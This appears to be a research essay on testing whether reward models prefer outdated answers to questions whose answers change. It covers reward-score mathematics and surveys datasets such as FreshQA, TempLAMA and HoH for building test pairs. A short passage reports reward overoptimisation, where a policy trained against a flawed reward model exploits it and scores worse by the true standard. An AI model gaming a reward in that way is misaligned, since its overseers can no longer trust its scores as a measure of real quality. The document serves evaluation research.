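# Testing whether reward models prefer outdated answers, using questions whose answers change

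## What it means for a reward model to prefer an outdated answer

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's responses to a prompt. Developers train it on human or AI preferences between responses, and they use its scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several chatbot responses. They use it in place of human readers, whose judgements cost too much to collect for every response. Its weights stay fixed after training, but the answers to some questions change, such as who holds a ministerial post or a record. A reward model may therefore score a formerly correct answer higher than the current one, and a chatbot trained on such scores would learn to repeat the outdated answer.

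*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple example of an outdated answer. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2-7B-Chat, an openly available language model with training data up to September 2022, named Thomas Tuchel. The coach in April 2026 was Luis Enrique. If April 2026 is the evaluation date, meaning the date as of which someone judges the response, then "Luis Enrique" is the current answer. "Thomas Tuchel" is an outdated answer, because it was once correct but no longer is. "Jürgen Klopp", a well-known coach who has never held the post, is a never-true answer, meaning one that is plausible and of the same type but was not correct at any date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* calls the outdated kind of error "stale recall" and the never-true kind "confabulation", while *Stale-Document Poisoning*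 (2026) contrasts a "timely" answer with a "superseded" one.

Saying that a reward model prefers the outdated answer means only that it scores "Thomas Tuchel" higher than "Luis Enrique" for the same question. No published benchmark appears to make exactly this comparison on reward models, and most of the evidence comes from related systems.

### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set out for summaries of Reddit posts. Human evaluators chose the better of two summaries. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the log odds that the evaluators would judge a given summary the better one. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn more reward, with the reward model's output as the reward. *Training language models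 to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the same steps to GPT-3 and a broad range of written instructions to produce InstructGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the origins of RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as computer science.

What turns comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Write r(q, a) for the score that the reward model gives to response a to question q. The probability that a reader prefers a to another response b is then

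P(a preferred to b | q) = σ( r(q, a) − r(q, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. If the labeller chose a over b, the training loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ( r(q, a) − r(q, b) ),

averaged over all the pairs in the dataset. A pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by two points costs 0.13. The same pair ranked wrongly by two points costs 2.13, so training works hardest on the pairs it has in the wrong order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

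Since only differences enter the formula, a constant added to every score for one question changes nothing. Add c(q) to both scores:

[ r(q, a) + c(q) ] − [ r(q, b) + c(q) ] = r(q, a) − r(q, b).

The probability and the loss stay the same, so training never determines the constant. For this reason, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model's scores to a common zero point before comparing models. A score of 4 for "Thomas Tuchel" therefore cannot be compared with a score of 2 for the correct answer to another question. The meaningful quantity is the reward margin, the score of the current response minus the score of the outdated response to the same prompt. A negative margin means the model prefers the outdated answer, and the share of pairs with a negative margin is the outdated-preference rate. The size of a margin is harder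 to interpret than its sign, because two reward models may spread their scores over different ranges.

### What the scores do to a chatbot

In reinforcement learning, developers usually reward high scores while penalising the chatbot for drifting too far from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard result for the ideal outcome of that bargain: the trained model's probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(β · r(q, a)), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Apply this to the two coaches and the effect of a bad margin becomes easy to compute:

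odds of "Tuchel" against "Luis Enrique" after training = odds before training × exp(−β × reward margin).

With β equal to 1, a margin of −1 multiplies the odds of the outdated answer by 2.7, and a margin of −3 multiplies them by 20. Any constant c(q) also cancels here, since it changes both probabilities by the same factor. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states as a lemma that reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy (the model being trained). Real training only approximates this optimum, so the odds indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

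The second use, best-of-n sampling, doesn't change the chatbot's weights. The chatbot writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Only the sign of the margin matters here, and a rare error in the chatbot's responses can become a common one in the final answers. Suppose the chatbot gives the correct answer, Luis Enrique, nine times in ten and Tuchel once in ten, and the reward model always scores Tuchel higher. With 16 independent responses, at least one names Tuchel 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), and the system picks it whenever it appears, so the final answer is correct only 19% of the time.

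More selection against a flawed score can thus make results worse, and Gao and colleagues measured the general effect. They used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for human labellers, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised a policy against the smaller models. The large model's score for the policy's outputs first rose and then fell, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same kind of setup with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard, and fitted a new law for how performance depends on the amount of optimisation. Neither experiment isolated factual errors, and the design would miss some of them. If the large and small models have learned the same outdated fact, the policy appears to improve as it moves towards that fact.

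### Scalar reward models and LLM judges

In their experiments, Gao and colleagues used reward models that were language models with an added "scalar head", a final layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. This kind of model, called a scalar reward model, gives a tester only a score, with no explanation.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare responses in words. It can do the same job as a reward model, and the literature's terms for the two overlap. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, counts the LLM judge as the most common type of "generative" reward model, meaning one that gives its score as text. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) instead uses "LLM-as-a-judge" only for off-the-shelf models without special training, and puts models trained to write judgements in a separate family.

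The result of a test for outdated answers can depend on whether the judge rates or ranks the answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, asked LLM judges to rate each of four candidate responses from 1 to 10, and the judges tended to give several candidates the same rating. A judge that gives both the current and former coach an 8 has a reward margin of zero, so it shows no preference for either answer. Asking the judge to rank the two side by side avoids most such ties but is a different task. Having a judge write out its reasons does not supply facts it lacks. *OpenReward* (2025) identifies lack of knowledge as a limitation of generative reward models and aims to fix it for long and complex responses.

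### Three dates that can make a reward model old

A scalar reward model usually begins as an ordinary language model and inherits its parametric knowledge, meaning what is stored in the model's weights rather than supplied in a prompt. The first date that matters is therefore the base model's knowledge cutoff, after which its training data holds little or nothing. Developers often publish this date, but it can be misleading. *Dated Data* (2024) measured how well language models predict successive versions of the same documents and took the date of the best-predicted version as the "effective" cutoff for that source. For many models, newer ones especially, this was far from the reported date. The two main causes were that web crawls contain a good deal of material older than the crawl itself and that deduplication is imperfect. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found three different cutoffs for a single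 model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B: July 2024 according to the developer, September 2023 based on the benchmark's questions about dated events, and September 2021 based on the model's answer when asked. Sorting test questions into "before" and "after" by the declared date alone would misplace the ten months of events between the first two dates.

The second date is when people or AI systems labelled the preference pairs. A labeller in 2019 who chose "Thomas Tuchel" over another name was right, and the loss raised the score of "Tuchel". The loss has no term for the date, so the same label still raises that score in a training run years later. A lecture that accompanies the RLHF Book warns that preferences drift during and after labelling. Facts change too, but a record of who held which post can show exactly when a label became outdated.

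The third date is when developers last trained the reward model. The weights can't reflect anything later, but recent training does not make the other two dates recent. A developer can train a reward model today on a base model from last year and labels from the year before. Reward models also stay in use for a long time. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including one from 2023. Three of the others shared a training pipeline but had different base models. A setup like that would let a tester vary the first date while keeping the other two nearly constant.

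Fresh labels may not make up for an old base model. The closest evidence concerns values. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from two base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, on identical preference data with identical settings. The Llama versions gave higher scores to words of achievement such as "success", and the Gemma versions to words of attachment such as "love". In a run on some 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, then levelled off after about a third of the training without closing. Training on around 100,000 pairs reduced it more, though reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed. If a broad leaning survives that much training, a single fact probably survives more easily, since a preference dataset may contain no comparisons about who coaches Paris Saint-Germain. This is an inference, because the experiment did not test facts.

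### Three explanations for the same score

If a reward model scores "Thomas Tuchel" above "Luis Enrique", the simplest explanation is that it lacks the new fact because its base model's data ends before the change. In that case, "Luis Enrique" should score about the same as "Jürgen Klopp", since the data wouldn't link either name more closely to the job, and "Tuchel" should score above both. A newer base model would fix this.

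Alternatively, the reward model may hold both facts but favour the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found this pattern in four open-weight language models. It kept only the cases in which a model could produce the newer fact when the prompt contained a cue about time, and the models still preferred the older fact in 4.1% to 10.3% of them. The smallest model had the lowest rate, so the problem does not seem to be limited to small models, though the four differed in too many other ways to attribute the trend to size. A reward model with this problem should score "Luis Enrique" above "Klopp" but below "Tuchel", and a date in the prompt should help. More recent training data might do little, because the model already holds the newer fact.

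The remaining possibility is that the score depends on some feature of the two responses other than the coach's dates in office. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tests a reward model built on Qwen3-32B with the question "What is the capital of Italy?" The bare answer "Rome" scored highest. "It is Rome" and "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" scored lower, though both are also correct, and false additions such as "Rome, GA" lowered the score too. Correctness and wording both affected the score, and a single score cannot show how much each contributed.

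Length is the best-known feature of this sort, and it can raise or lower an answer's score depending on the reward model. Fein and colleagues paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers in a short version (171 words on average) and a padded one (477 words). The older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the bias toward long answers, picked it less often. Expressing doubt also had an effect: when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average across the five models. Current answers to changing questions often include this kind of caution ("as of early 2026, I believe..."). If the outdated response states its answer flatly, the reward model may prefer it because of the caution in the current one.

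It is harder to rule out that a reward model prefers an outdated answer because the name is more familiar. Someone who held a post for years has usually been written about more than a successor appointed last month. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every single-token response to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words that are more frequent in English tended to score higher. For that question, the effect was significant in eight of the ten models, and in five after controlling for how positive the words were. These were questions of taste, with no correct answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found something similar on factual multiple-choice questions, in language models that were not reward models. When "none of the above"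 was correct, they chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. Including an equally famous name that was never correct helps to separate the effect of familiarity from that of having once been correct. If "Klopp", who never held the job, also outscores "Luis Enrique", the reward model may be rewarding a famous name. If only "Tuchel" does, the more likely reason is that he once held the job.

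## Question sets whose answers change, and which of them keep the old answer

To compare "Luis Enrique" with "Thomas Tuchel" and "Jürgen Klopp", a tester needs to know who has coached Paris Saint-Germain and when. Doing this for hundreds of questions requires a dataset. Researchers have published many sets of questions whose answers change, but they built most of them to test whether a chatbot gives the current answer, so many sets contain only that answer. Testing a reward model also requires an answer that used to be correct and the dates between which it was correct. Those dates show whether the change came before or after the reward model's knowledge cutoff. They also let the tester run a date control by showing the reward model the same question and responses with an evaluation date before the change. The preferred answer should then reverse.

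*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes questions that name a time ("Who was the President of the USA in 2023?") from questions that ask about the present without naming a date ("Who is the President of the USA?"). Only answers to the second kind can become outdated, because the correct answer to a question about 2023 stays correct. A tester can often turn a dated question into a present one by removing the year.

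### Answers that people update by hand

FreshQA, introduced in *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023), is a set of 600 questions whose maintainers revise the answers as the world changes. Language-technology researchers and paid freelancers wrote questions that a person might plausibly type into a search engine. The questions fall into four types, each with 125 questions in the test set and 25 in a development set. The answer to a never-changing question, such as which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping, almost never changes. The answer to a slow-changing question, such as how many vehicle models Tesla offers, changes over several years, and the answer to a fast-changing question, such as what Brad Pitt's most recent film is, changes within a year or less. False-premise questions, such as "When did the UK adopt the Euro?", rest on a mistake that a good response points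 out.

Only the slow-changing and fast-changing questions can supply pairs, which leaves 250 questions from the test set and 50 from the development set. A question's type can change. For example, "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise when Vu and colleagues wrote their paper, but it would become fast-changing if he married again.

With so few pairs, the result can't be very precise. If a reward model prefers the outdated answer in half of 250 pairs, the 95% margin of error on its outdated-preference rate is

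1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 250) ≈ 0.062,

or about 6 percentage points. That is enough to reveal a large problem, but not to rank reward models whose rates lie close together. The usable number is probably smaller than 250, because some slow-changing answers haven't changed for many years.

For each FreshQA question, the writers gave the year the answer last changed and a web page that supports the answer. Vu and colleagues added other acceptable forms of the answer, such as different names for the same person, and a date for the next review. They left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, since nobody could have kept those answers up to date by hand. FreshQA has a rough date for the latest change but no field for the previous answer. For example, the United Nations has had 193 members since South Sudan joined in 2011. A tester given the year 2011 would know where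 to look for the earlier answer, 192, but would still have to look it up.

Old releases of the dataset can fill some of these gaps. The maintainers promise updates "weekly or upon request", and their repository, FreshLLMs, links to earlier versions, each a separate spreadsheet. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, copied the repository's front page in May 2025. That copy lists 54 dated releases from 26 February 2024 to 6 May 2025, mostly a week apart, with a longest gap of 47 days over the winter of 2024–25. A tester can compare two releases and pick out the questions whose answers differ. The answer in the earlier release is then a candidate for the outdated answer, and the two release dates show roughly when the maintainers changed it.

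An entry may differ between releases because the maintainers corrected a mistake, added another spelling or reworded the question, not because the true answer changed. If they corrected a mistake, the earlier answer was never true, and using it as an outdated answer would mislabel the pair. As a first check, if the recorded year of last change is well before both releases, a correction is more likely than a real change. Changes before February 2024 don't appear in these spreadsheets, though the 2023 paper prints some as examples.

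The newest release in that copy is dated 6 May 2025, with another promised a week later. A tester who used the May 2025 spreadsheet in October 2026 as the answer key, the record of which answer is correct during which period, would be relying on a key 17 months old, and many of its fast-changing answers would be out of date. Benchmarks other than FreshQA also age. *When Benchmarks Age* (2026) found that a considerable share of the items in five popular factuality benchmarks were outdated. An old release is still useful for building test pairs, because its superseded answers can supply the outdated half of a pair.

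### What FreshQA's grading rules would do to a pair

FreshQA's relaxed grading requires only that the main answer be correct, while its strict grading also requires every other claim in the response to be accurate and up to date. Under both, the response must give a definite answer, and approximate numbers are usually not accepted. For example, "over 20" is not accepted for the number of books Colleen Hoover has published, because the answer key gives 25.

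Under both of FreshQA's grading modes, a response is wrong if its main answer is outdated or was never true. A chatbot's score is therefore the share of questions it gets right, and doesn't separate outdated answers from those that were never true. Measuring a preference for outdated answers requires that separation.

The rules for grading cautious responses could also change which response in a pair should win. Vu and colleagues give the example of a response that opens "As of my knowledge cutoff date in September 2021" and then gives 193 as the number of UN members. It passes Relaxed grading because the number is right, but fails Strict grading because the reader can't tell whether the number still holds. A response with the same opening passes both when it names Ali Daei as the first footballer to score 100 international goals, because that fact can't change. If a tester adds such an opening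 to a correct current answer and compares it with an outdated answer stated without caution, only the current answer passes Relaxed grading, but both fail Strict grading, which leaves no correct preference to test.

Extra detail causes a similar problem. One sample response correctly names Max Verstappen as the latest Formula 1 champion, then adds a biography with several errors. The response passes under Relaxed grading but fails under Strict. If a reward model gave it a low score, the cause could be either the errors in the biography or outdated information about the champion. Short responses that contain only the answer avoid this problem.

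Two of the paper's authors independently graded 100 responses and agreed on 99% of them under Relaxed and 96% under Strict, so people can apply the rules consistently. FreshEval, a language model that grades a response using the question and a list of valid answers, agreed with them about as well. A reward model usually has no such list and must rely on its parametric knowledge to recognise the current answer. FreshEval's agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a reward model would prefer the right response.

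Sometimes an old answer becomes correct again. When Vu and colleagues wrote, *Succession* had won the most recent Emmy for outstanding drama series, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could give the right answer from old information. A pair needs a current answer and an outdated answer that differ on the evaluation date, so a former winner that is also the current winner can't be the outdated answer.

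### Questions from the week's news

For *RealTime QA*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) published about 30 multiple-choice questions every Saturday at 3 am GMT, taking about ten each from that week's news quizzes on the websites of CNN, USA Today and The Week. Anyone could submit a system's answers until the next batch appeared. By 2 June 2023, the project had 1,470 questions from almost a year of live testing and another 2,886 from earlier quizzes.

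These questions are recent by design, but most don't come with an outdated answer. For example, if a quiz asks which team won last Sunday's final, no team was the correct answer a week earlier, because the final had not been played. An older reward model therefore has no outdated answer to prefer, and may just lack the information. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026), which uses freshly collected news to test how well language models search the web, probably has the same problem.

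A few news questions have earlier answers. Kasai and colleagues open their paper with "How many home runs has Shohei Ohtani hit so far this season?" Each home run makes the previous total outdated. But the dataset has no field for the previous total, and by the following spring "this season" refers to a different year.

The wrong options in the quizzes can't be assumed to be outdated answers, because they are there to make the quiz harder and need not have been correct at any date. If a reward model scored one above the correct option, that would show a factual error but not a preference for old facts. Wrong options are more useful as never-true answers, though a tester would still have to check each one, because a question about a new office-holder might well list the person who has just left.

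Some of the questions don't depend on recent information. For example, after Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, one quiz asked what year the browser first appeared. Kasai and colleagues put the share of such questions at about 10% in one passage and 12% in another. The answers to these questions won't change, so the questions can't form pairs either.

RealTime QA's quizzes become more useful as they age, because their answers can be reused as outdated ones. Suppose a quiz from September 2022 asked who had become British prime minister that week. The answer, Liz Truss, is still correct for that week. If the tester changes the question to "Who is the British prime minister?", "Liz Truss" becomes an outdated answer with a known starting date. The quiz therefore supplies the topic and the outdated answer, but the tester has to add the current answer and the date Truss left office.

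The project grew after 2023, but it is hard to tell by how much. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RealTime QA*, a page on the project's released results, lists 7,877 items, compared with 4,356 questions in June 2023. The page covers both multiple-choice and free-text results, so it may count some questions twice. The lab found no clear licence for the data. New questions depended on the project's researchers extracting quizzes each week, so a tester should confirm that the quiz still runs before relying on it.

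### Facts with years attached

Unlike FreshQA and RealTime QA, TempLAMA stores a series of answers to the same question, with the years in which each was correct. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues built it from Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit, in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021). Wikidata records a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, often with a start and end date. In one such fact, the subject is "Paris Saint-Germain", the relation is "head coach" and the object is "Thomas Tuchel".

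Dhingra and colleagues built the question set from a November 2020 copy of Wikidata. They took the 482,000 facts that had a start or end date after 2010 and whose subject and object both had Wikipedia pages. Among these they looked for subjects with different objects at different times, and kept the nine relations with the most such cases. For each relation they took the 1,000 most frequent subjects and wrote a fill-in-the-blank statement, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___". They made a separate query for every year in which a fact held. The answer for 2012 is "Real Madrid", and the answer for 2019 is "Juventus FC".

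This produced 50,310 queries for the years 2010 to 2020. The number of possible pairs is much smaller, because a coach who stayed for five years accounts for at least five queries. Some relations also suit a test of outdated answers better than others, because a clean pair needs a relation with one correct answer at a time, so that a new answer makes the old one wrong. The table below gives counts from Dhingra and colleagues, and its last column shows how well each relation meets that requirement.

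| Relation | Queries | Does a new answer make the old one wrong? |
|---|---:|---|
| Employer | 9,049 | Not always: a person can have two employers |
| Member of sports team | 9,033 | Not always: a footballer can play for a club and a country |
| Position held | 7,343 | Not always: a politician can hold several posts |
| Political party | 7,324 | Usually |
| Head coach | 4,886 | Usually |
| Chairperson | 4,190 | Usually |
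| Head of government | 4,125 | Yes, apart from rare shared posts |
| Owned by | 2,688 | Not always: owners can share a company |
| Educated at | 1,672 | No: "attended" stays true after the person leaves |

Head coach, chairperson and head of government are the safest of these, and together they account for 13,201 queries, about a quarter of the set. But if a pair contrasts a person's old university with a newer one, both responses can be true, so a reward model that prefers the old one is not wrong.

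TempLAMA's years stop in 2020, so its last answer to a question may no longer be current. Ronaldo, for example, left Juventus in 2021. If a tester pairs "Real Madrid" as the outdated answer with "Juventus" as the current one, both are outdated in 2026, and the test credits a reward model for choosing the more recent of two wrong clubs. To avoid this, the tester can put an evaluation date in the prompt, such as 1 June 2019, and accept a test about the past. Alternatively, the tester can update the facts by looking up the same subjects and relations in Wikidata again. A value with a start date and no end date is then a candidate for the current answer, and the value that ended most recently is a candidate for the outdated one. For Paris Saint-Germain, a record that ended in November 2020 would stop at Tuchel, and the update would have to add every coach since.

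TempLAMA's dates can also be wrong or too coarse. Where Wikidata had no start date, Dhingra and colleagues assumed that the fact held from the beginning of their period, so some answers may appear valid for years when they were not. Calendar years also miss changes within a year. The paper gives Carlo Ancelotti as Real Madrid's coach in 2015, but he left that May and Rafael Benítez had the job for the rest of the year. TempLAMA accepts several correct answers when periods overlap, which works for grading a model's guess but not for a pair, where only one response should be correct. A tester should take the exact dates from Wikidata and avoid evaluation dates close to a change.

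Even rough dates can separate kinds of mistake that a plain accuracy score combines. Dhingra and colleagues give examples of wrong answers from a language model trained without dates. Asked for the chair of the US Federal Reserve in 2019, it gave an outdated answer, Janet Yellen, who had left the post the year before. Asked for the head of the UK government in 2011, it named Theresa May, who didn't take office until 2016. A preference for familiar names could produce either mistake, so a date control should include evaluation dates from before and after the answer changes.

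### Old answers from Wikipedia's edits

Ouyang and colleagues built HoH to study what happens when a search returns outdated documents, so each of its 96,124 questions has a current answer and at least one outdated answer, along with the Wikipedia sentence that supports each answer. Of the sets considered here, HoH comes closest to providing ready-made pairs of old and new answers.

The questions come from comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia dated from 1 June to 1 November 2024. A program first found about 3.7 million sentences that differed between two copies of the same article. Simple rules removed three-quarters of these edits, including spelling corrections and changes from a pronoun to a name. A small language model then classified each remaining edit by whether it changed a fact, and rejected 86%, leaving 133,973. For each of these, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, wrote one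 question and two conflicting short answers, one from the old sentence and one from the new. It also reviewed the results, and the program discarded any question that still failed after three attempts. When a fact changed again in a later month, the program kept the question, added the newest answer and marked the previous one as outdated. As a result, 4,268 questions have two or more outdated answers, and 66 have five.

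The filtering matters because most edits don't reflect any change in the world. To train the small model, three annotators labelled about 2,000 edits that had already passed the simple rules, and only about 400 of them changed a fact. Ouyang and colleagues also tried the method of an earlier dataset, EvolvingQA, which in their description treats all edits alike. It was right 21% of the time on their test data, compared with 97% for their own model. Their model had an advantage because they trained it on edits of the same kind, but the comparison shows that a simple search for differences would produce many false pairs. Comparing FreshQA's old spreadsheets could produce false pairs in the same way.

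In a manual check of 500 questions, annotators found that the two answers differed in every case, that the answers matched the text in 99.2% and that the question was clear and complete in 98.4%. This is strong evidence that the questions reflect Wikipedia's edits accurately, but it doesn't show that the old sentences were ever true. If an editor replaced a wrong number with the right one, HoH would record the wrong number as outdated, although it was never true. The annotators compared the answers with Wikipedia's text, so their check would not have caught this error.

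Three of the paper's examples show how much the pairs vary in quality. "Who is the current Master of the Horse?" asks about a post in the British royal household, and the answer changed from Lord de Mauley to Lord Ashton of Hyde. One person holds the post at a time, so this is a clean pair. Another question asks for the median income in Otago, a region of New Zealand, and the answer changed from $30,000 to $39,100. Each figure may be correct for its own year, so neither is clearly wrong unless the question gives a date. The third is about a Wikipedia article whose tables of appearances and goals for Jamaica's football team are correct up to a particular match, and it asks who the opponent was in that match. Few people would ever ask this, and a reward model's score on it would reveal little about the model's knowledge of football.

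In all three examples, the dates stored in HoH are those of the monthly Wikipedia copies, so they give the order of the answers and show when Wikipedia's text changed, but not when the fact did. The Jamaica question's oldest answer, Canada, comes from a sentence that is correct "as of 21 November 2023", but the dataset dates it 1 June 2024, more than six months later. A tester who wants a date control has to look up the real dates, or choose an evaluation date far enough back that the old answer was clearly still correct.

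Nor is HoH's current answer necessarily current any longer. In its last monthly update, 1,828 of the 76,862 existing questions needed a new answer, or 2.4%. If that rate had applied equally to every question for the 23 months to October 2026, the share with a superseded answer would be

1 − (1 − 0.024)²³ ≈ 0.43.

The true share is probably lower, since some questions change repeatedly while others change once in a decade. The monthly rate fell as the dataset grew, from 4.0% in the first update to 2.4% in the last. Even so, a tester can't use the November 2024 answers without checking them. The dataset is large enough that the tester can check only part of it, because a few thousand carefully checked pairs would be plenty.

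Ouyang and colleagues describe HoH's annotations of outdated answers as the first, but in their own comparison they credit CLARK-News, a set of 1,409 questions from 2024, with a record of how each answer changed over time. People compiled CLARK-News by hand, which limits its size and makes it hard to keep up to date. Two other sets in the comparison, GrowOVER (1,257 questions) and PAT-Questions (6,172), have automatic procedures for rechecking earlier questions, but neither marks its outdated answers. Ouyang and colleagues also list FreshQA as a set whose old questions nobody rechecks, but FreshQA's long list of weekly releases contradicts this.

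*DynaQuest* (Lin, Li and Ng, 2025) also uses changes in Wikipedia, but takes them from infoboxes, the panels of basic facts at the side of an article. An infobox usually labels each fact, so a changed entry beside "head coach" is easier to interpret than a changed sentence. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page, so a tester can recover the previous entry.

### Matching the changes to a reward model's cutoff

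The same question can test different things depending on a reward model's knowledge cutoff. HoH's prompts give December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.1. If a reward model built on Llama 3.1 scored the previous coach above one appointed in August 2024, it would probably lack the new fact. A reward model whose base model has a cutoff in 2026 has probably seen both names, so the same result would more likely reflect a preference for the old answer.

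TempLAMA's changes up to 2020 and HoH's changes in 2024 can test whether a recent reward model favours old facts even when the new ones predate its training cutoff. They can't test what the model does when its training data lacks the new fact, because that requires changes from after the cutoff. RealTime QA was designed to supply recent facts, but it seldom includes the old answers. A tester who needs recent facts paired with old answers will have to build new pairs using an existing method.

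Wikidata is the easier starting point. A query for heads of government, head coaches and chairpersons who took office after the cutoff would return the new name, the old name and usually the dates, and a tester could check each case against a news report. The questions would all be about who holds a post. Running HoH's method on two recent copies of Wikipedia would cover more subjects, from sport to finance, but would take more computing and checking. FreshQA has few slow-changing and fast-changing questions, but people wrote them to sound like real searches, so they can help test whether results from fill-in-the-blank templates also hold for ordinary questions.

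| Set | Source of the questions | Refreshing of answers | Outdated answer | Dates | Work left for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | People wrote 600 questions | Weekly or on request; releases listed to May 2025 | Not in the same file; old releases contain some | Year of last change and next review date | Compare releases and confirm that the fact changed |
| RealTime QA | News quizzes, about 30 questions a week | New questions replace old ones | No; wrong options are not outdated answers | Week of the quiz | Reword old questions and find the current answer |
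| LiveNewsBench | Recent news | Regular updates | Unlikely for new events | Recent by design | Find questions that had an earlier answer |
| TempLAMA | Wikidata facts in nine relations, 50,310 queries | Fixed at November 2020 | Yes, for 2010–2020 | Years of validity | Extend to today and drop relations with several true answers |
| HoH | Edits to Wikipedia, 96,124 questions | Monthly, June to November 2024 | Yes, one to five per question | Dates of the Wikipedia copies | Recheck current answers, find real dates and remove odd questions |
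| CLARK-News | People compiled 1,409 questions | By hand | Yes | Order of the answers over time | Recheck current answers |
| GrowOVER | Wikipedia, 1,257 questions | Automatic, with earlier questions checked again | Not marked | Successive versions of the dataset | Recover old answers from earlier versions |
| PAT-Questions | Automatic, 6,172 questions | Automatic, with earlier questions checked again | Not marked | Successive versions of the dataset | Recover old answers from earlier versions |
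| DynaQuest | Changes in Wikipedia infoboxes | Automatic construction | Recoverable from page histories | Edit dates in page histories | Separate real changes from corrections |

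## Turning a question into a current and an outdated response

A tester who has a question and a dated record of its answers must then write the responses for the reward model to score. The procedure proposed below combines methods from other studies. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* gives rules for choosing dated changes. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* sorts a model's answers about who holds a post into current holders, past holders and names with no recorded term in that post. *Stale-Document Poisoning* changes only the evaluation date in the prompt. All three studied language models that answer questions, while Fein and colleagues used reward models to score short templated answers.

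### The procedure

1. Choose a fact that changed on a known date and has only one correct answer at a time.
2. Write a question that states the evaluation date, such as "Today is 7 October 2026. Who is the head coach of Paris Saint-Germain?"
3. Write a one-sentence template for the response. Fill it once with the current answer, once with the outdated answer and once with a never-true answer.
4. Check that the three responses match in length, punctuation and format, and that none of them contains a date, a hedge or an explanation.
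5. Give the reward model the question with each response separately, and record the three scores.
6. Run a date control: change the evaluation date to one before the fact changed, leave everything else alone, and score the same three responses again.
7. Do the same with facts that never changed, to find out how often the reward model ranks any correct answer above a wrong one.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* selected its facts by applying four automatic checks to Wikidata's records of office-holders. The old holder's term had to end when the new one's began, which excluded posts that stood empty for a while. The old holder had to have served for a minimum time, because someone who lasted a few weeks leaves little text for a model to learn from. Only one person could hold the post at a time, and each name needed a standard English form. This left 8,746 changes between 2010 and 2024, in five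 kinds of post including head of government, chief executive and head coach. The same checks would work for testing a reward model, though a tester would also need later changes to cover facts from after the model's knowledge cutoff.

The best outdated answer is usually the one that was correct when the training data for the reward model's base model ended. Suppose that data ended in December 2023, and a club appointed one coach in 2024 and another in 2025. The base model has seen neither appointment, so a pair made from those two names can't show a preference for an old fact. The better outdated answer would therefore be the club's coach in December 2023. If the cutoff is uncertain, the tester can score every outdated answer and see which scores highest.

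Questions about unchanging facts provide a baseline. If a reward model ranks the correct answer above a wrong one for only 65% of them, its preference for the outdated answer on 35% of the changing questions may have nothing to do with the answer's age. FreshQA's never-changing questions could serve as the baseline, but they cover different subjects from the changing ones. Adding a date to a changing question gives a closer match, since the answer to "Who coached Paris Saint-Germain in March 2019?" will always be Thomas Tuchel.

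### A board-game prize as an example

One of FreshQA's fast-changing questions is "Which game won the Spiel des Jahres award most recently?" The Spiel des Jahres is a German prize that a jury gives to one board game each year. When Vu and colleagues published the question in 2023, the answer was Dorfromantik. The award's website lists the later winners: Sky Team (Spiel des Jahres, 2024), Bomb Busters (Spiel des Jahres, 2025) and "Dito! (JinxO)" (Spiel des Jahres, 2026).

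With an evaluation date of 7 October 2026, the current answer is Dito!, and Bomb Busters is the most recent of several outdated answers. For the date control, the tester needs a day on which Bomb Busters was still the latest winner. Pegasus Spiele's *Bomb Busters Game of the Year 2025* (2025), a press release from the game's publisher, dates the award to 13 July 2025. The German board-game magazine spielbox (2026) reported the nominees for the next award on 19 May 2026. Any day between those two dates works, and 1 March 2026 is far from both.

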